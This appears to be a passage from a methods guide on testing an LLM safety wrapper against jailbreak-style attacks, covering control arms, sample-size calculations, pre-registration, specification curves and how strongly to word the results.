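Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over 20 multi-agent designs, none of which had a real advantage. An analysis that did not account for the search wrongly certified a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for one that did.

The builders then freeze the wrapper, including every prompt, setting and retry rule, and don't change it whatever the held-out results show. Khan and colleagues, for example, had rejected one redesign because it failed their acceptance test by causing one extra unsafe reply on Claude Haiku 4.5. On the 290 held-out items, the redesign's rate of unsafe replies on GPT-5.3-Codex was 0%, compared with 1.9% for the version they had kept. They still didn't switch, because confirming the redesign would have required another set of unseen items.

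### Seven arms

Every held-out model answers the same items in seven arms. Some arms can share calls. The full wrapper's draft is also the reply for the arm with only the safety prompt, and the arm with only the critic reviews the bare model's reply.

| Arm | New calls per item | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 1 | None (the starting point) |
| Generic reminder | 1 | Any request to be careful would do as well |
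| Placebo prompt | 1 | The safety prompt works only because it is long |
| Compute-matched baseline: majority of nine bare replies | 8 | The gain comes from extra computation |
| Safety prompt alone | 1 | The critic adds nothing |
| Critic alone | 2 | The safety prompt adds nothing |
| Full wrapper | 2 | None (the system under test) |

The placebo should be compared with the safety prompt alone, since each takes one call. With 100-token requests and 400-token replies, the full wrapper uses up to about 3,600 tokens, and nine bare replies use about 4,500. The testers adjust the number of replies for each model.

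The test also needs checks that the arms don't provide. The harmless requests show whether the wrapper merely makes models refuse more, blind scoring with human checks addresses judge bias, and the held-out models show whether the wrapper suits only the development models. Fixed attack sets can overstate protection, so the testers should also adapt some attacks to the wrapper.

The two component arms complete a two-by-two comparison. Here are some invented ASRs for one model:

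| | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety prompt | 12% | 9% |
| With safety prompt | 8% | 7% |

The safety prompt alone lowers ASR by 4 points, and the critic alone lowers it by 3. If the effects added up, the full wrapper would have an ASR of 5%. It has 7%, so the two parts mostly stop the same attacks. Once the safety prompt is in place, adding the critic lowers ASR by only one more point and can triple the number of calls. Comparing only the full wrapper with the bare model would show a 5-point drop in ASR, but not how little the critic adds to the safety prompt.

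A single component can have a lower unsafe rate than the full wrapper. In the second round of Enmo tuning, Khan and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 2.7% on GPT-5.3-Codex with spotlighting alone and 5.4% with the full wrapper. The difference was not significant, and the judge's error on injections affected both figures.

### How many items?

*Power* is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. For McNemar's test, it depends on how many items change their result as well as on the net improvement. Suppose the wrapper fixes a share f of the attacks and breaks a share b. Let c = f + b be the share that changes and d = f − b the net improvement. The number of attacks needed is

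n = (z₁ × √c + z₂ × √(c − d²))² / d²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two screening tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*.

If the wrapper fixes 7% of attacks and breaks 2%, then c is 0.09 and d is 0.05:

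n = (1.96 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.296)² / 0.0025 ≈ 280

A test with 280 attacks has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement on one model, but six independent tests of that size have only a 26% chance of all detecting it.

For an 80% chance that all six tests succeed, each needs a power of 0.8^(1/6), or 96.3%. That raises z₂ to 1.79 and n to about 500 attacks per model.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a slightly simpler formula that gives 275 and 493. Kotawala also warns that power calculators are commonly misused for paired data. Three of the five tools and formulas compared are easy to misuse this way, and they then give half the right number of items. In one example, the mistake gave 515 items instead of 1,028. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* shows that the exact version of McNemar's test, which uses coin-toss probabilities, has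 less power than the large-sample version, so it needs more items than these formulas suggest.

Pairing still saves a lot of data. Gringras calculated that 500 items per condition would give 80% power to detect a drop of 5.8 points from a score of 90%, treating the two conditions as separate samples. With 500 pairs, if the result differs between conditions in 9% of them, a paired test can detect a drop of about 3.8 points with the same power.

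The guesses for f and b matter more than the choice of formula, and they will probably differ between models. On a safer model, the wrapper might fix 3% of attacks and break 1%. Detecting that difference takes about 780 attacks for one model alone. In the third round of Enmo tests, 10 of 290 items were fixed and 3 were broken on GPT-5.3-Codex. If those were the true rates, the test would have needed about 600 items, twice as many as it had. Test sets with several versions of the same attack need even more items.

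The harmless requests need their own calculation, because the aim is to rule out a rise rather than detect a fall. For a margin m and no true change in over-refusal,

n = (1.645 + z₂)² × c / m²

If the wrapper changes the result on 4% of harmless requests, half in each direction, a test with a 3-point margin needs about 275 harmless requests to give one model an 80% chance of passing. For an 80% chance that all six models pass, it needs about 525 per model. With 500 attacks and 500 harmless requests per model, the chance that every model passes both the attack test and the harmless-request test is about 61%.

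Narrower margins require more test items. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimates how many items are needed to show that compressed models are as accurate as the originals. The median was 1,855 items for a margin of 2 points. The benchmark MMLU needed 2,164 and the harder GPQA only 749, because the number depends on how many answers change, not on how difficult the questions are.

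The wrapper's advantage over the reminder will probably be smaller than its advantage over the bare model. If 4% of all attacks succeed with the reminder but fail with the wrapper, and 2.5% do the reverse, detecting the difference on one model would take nearly 2,300 attacks. Comparing averages across all six models is more realistic. That gives 3,000 pairs of results, though from only 500 different attacks.

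Even with these numbers, the test may not support a claim about other models. If ASR falls by an average of 5 points across six models, the prediction interval for another model excludes zero only when the standard deviation of the six measured effects is below 1.8 points. Noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

### Counting the calls

| Stage | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
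| Tuning the wrapper | 20 versions × 3 models × 200 items × 3 calls | 36,000 |
| Tuning the reminder | 20 versions × 3 models × 200 items | 12,000 |
| Tuning the compute-matched baseline | 3 models × 200 items × 9 replies | 5,400 |
| Scoring during tuning, one judge | 24,000 final replies + 5,400 samples | 29,400 |
| Main test | 6 models × 1,000 items × 16 calls | 96,000 |
| Sorting the nine replies into refusals and answers | 6 models × 1,000 items × 9 replies | 54,000 |
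| Scoring the main test, two judges | 6 models × 1,000 items × 7 arms × 2 judges | 84,000 |
| Total | | 316,800 |

The total is an upper limit, because the model revises its answer only when the critic objects. People also need to check the judges. Labelling the bare and wrapped replies to 100 attacks on each model would take about 40 hours, at two minutes for each of the 1,200 replies.

A tester with a smaller budget can drop arms in this order:

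1. **Critic alone.** The tester can no longer tell whether the critic would do as well without the safety prompt. The result for the full wrapper is unaffected.
2. **Placebo prompt.** The tester can no longer credit the safety prompt's content rather than its length. A buyer may not mind, since the wrapper works equally well either way.
3. **Compute-matched baseline.** This is the most expensive arm, so it is worth first cutting it to three replies. A win over three replies would leave extra computation as a possible reason.

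The four remaining arms take five calls per item, or 30,000 in the main test. The tester can still claim that the wrapper, using up to three times as many calls, reduced harmful replies on the held-out models more than a one-sentence reminder did. The test still needs the harmless requests to show any extra refusals. The tester can also drop held-out models, but the claim then covers fewer models.

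### Registering the plan

*Pre-registration* means filing a dated plan in a public registry before collecting the data. The plan for this test contains the claim, the definition of eligible models, the frozen wrapper and baselines, the items, the judges, the main tests, the margins and the rules for missing replies.

Gringras registered hypotheses, scoring rules and equivalence margins on the Open Science Framework, a widely used registry, and logged nine deviations. Four concerned details that the final study brought back into line with the plan, such as which tools the ReAct agent had. The other five remained:

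- a different main statistical model
- a sixth base model
- fewer alternative analyses
- a lower limit on reply length, caused by a configuration error
- a main analysis restricted to short inputs.

Readers can use a log of changes to judge whether any of them could have produced the result. Gringras added the sycophancy benchmark in an addendum, after realising that the registered items tested factual knowledge about AI rather than sycophancy.

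Registration also lets readers see which predictions failed. Gringras predicted that the critic would make models refuse harmless requests more often, but the rise from 30.9% to 32.0% was not significant. Gringras also predicted that TruthfulQA scores would stay the same, but map-reduce lowered them by 19.3 points.

Plans can contain mistakes too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) registered forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking and amended the plan before the outcomes were examined. One registered rate, 74 incidents per 100,000 replies, should have been 267.7. The paper includes the corrected analysis and discloses that the error was found and corrected after the outcomes had been seen.

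Registration protects less well in tests of language models than in drug trials, because anyone can run an existing model many times before registering. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose testing on the first eligible model released after registration. They ran 11 set-ups on 20 models, using two labelling tasks with no true effect, such as spotting AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model released in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other.

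Chance probably explains part of this. On the second task, a set-up counted as producing a false effect if 53 of 100 answers went the desired way, which often happens by chance when the true rate is 50%. The tasks also had nothing to do with safety wrappers. But the precaution adds little delay, since the median wait for the next eligible model was 10.3 days, so the invented panel includes two unreleased models. The plan also needs a rule for skipping a new model that gives too many unreadable replies.

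### Specification curves

Even a registered analysis is only one of several reasonable ones. A *specification curve* shows the result under every combination of reasonable choices, sorted by size. Gringras listed 29 such choices in advance. The main curve varied three of them:

- the benchmarks (all four, or leaving out one of two)
- the models (all six, or leaving out one of two)
- unreadable answers (count them as unsafe, or drop them).

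That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 analyses. Map-reduce significantly reduced the odds of a safe response in all 18, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73. In a broader curve that varied nine choices on five models, map-reduce significantly reduced safety in 233 of its 256 analyses. The critic's result was much less stable. The critic lowered safety slightly in the main analysis but significantly improved it in 74.2% of its analyses in the broader curve, so a paper with a single analysis could have reported either result.

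For the invented wrapper, the choices might be two judges, two ways of counting partly harmful replies, two ways of handling requests that a provider blocks, and seven sets of models (all six, or leaving out each in turn). Combining these choices gives 56 analyses of the same replies, with no new calls to the base models.

Thomas and colleagues think such curves are not a sufficient safeguard on their own. A researcher who picks the choices after seeing the data can still leave out inconvenient ones, so the registered plan should list the choices.

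### What to report

PACE, the method for comparing systems at equal computation, includes a seven-item reporting card. For this wrapper, the items are:

1. The type of baseline and the resource it matches.
2. All six resources for both systems, with blanks for any that nobody measured.
3. Every token read or written, including the critic's instructions and any repeated text.
4. The ratio of the baseline's computation to the wrapper's.
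5. The gap between the wrapper and the compute-matched baseline, with a 95% interval.
6. The models, random seeds, tools and item-by-item logs.
7. The computation spent on tuning, including the versions that failed.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi designed the card for accuracy, so a safety report should add, for each model and arm, the number of attacks fixed and broken, harmless requests refused, requests blocked by the provider and replies missing. It should also give the judges' error rates with and without the wrapper, the exact model versions and the test dates. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a broader reporting scheme, also covers whether a publicly verifiable plan came before the evaluation.

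### From results to wording

In this table, "falls" means that ASR passes the registered test, and the margin is the 3-point limit on extra refusals of harmless requests.

| Result on the six held-out models | Strongest permitted wording |
|---|---|
| The wrapper runs on all six, but ASR does not fall even on average | "Compatible with models that accept a system prompt" |
| ASR falls on average, but not on every model | "Reduced harmful replies on average across these six models" |
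| ASR falls on two models after correction for multiple tests | "Reduced harmful replies on" the two models, by name |
| ASR falls on all six, but over-refusal exceeds the margin on some | "Reduced harmful replies on all six models, but may make some of them refuse noticeably more harmless requests" |
| ASR falls on all six within the margin, but the reminder does as well | "Reduced harmful replies on all six models, as did a one-sentence reminder" |
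| ASR falls on all six within the margin, but a baseline with no more computation does as well | "Reduced harmful replies on all six models, as did repeated sampling at no greater cost" |
| ASR falls on all six within the margin, but the safety prompt alone does as well as the full wrapper | "The safety prompt reduced harmful replies, and the critic had no demonstrated benefit" |
| ASR falls on all six within the margin, and the wrapper beats every control on average | "Reduced harmful replies on all six models, on average by more than a reminder, a placebo prompt or equal computation" |
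| The same, and the effects on every pair of models pass an equivalence test | The same, with "by similar amounts on each model" |
| ASR falls on all six within the margin, and the prediction interval lies wholly below zero | "Likely to reduce harmful replies on other models that meet the registered definition" |
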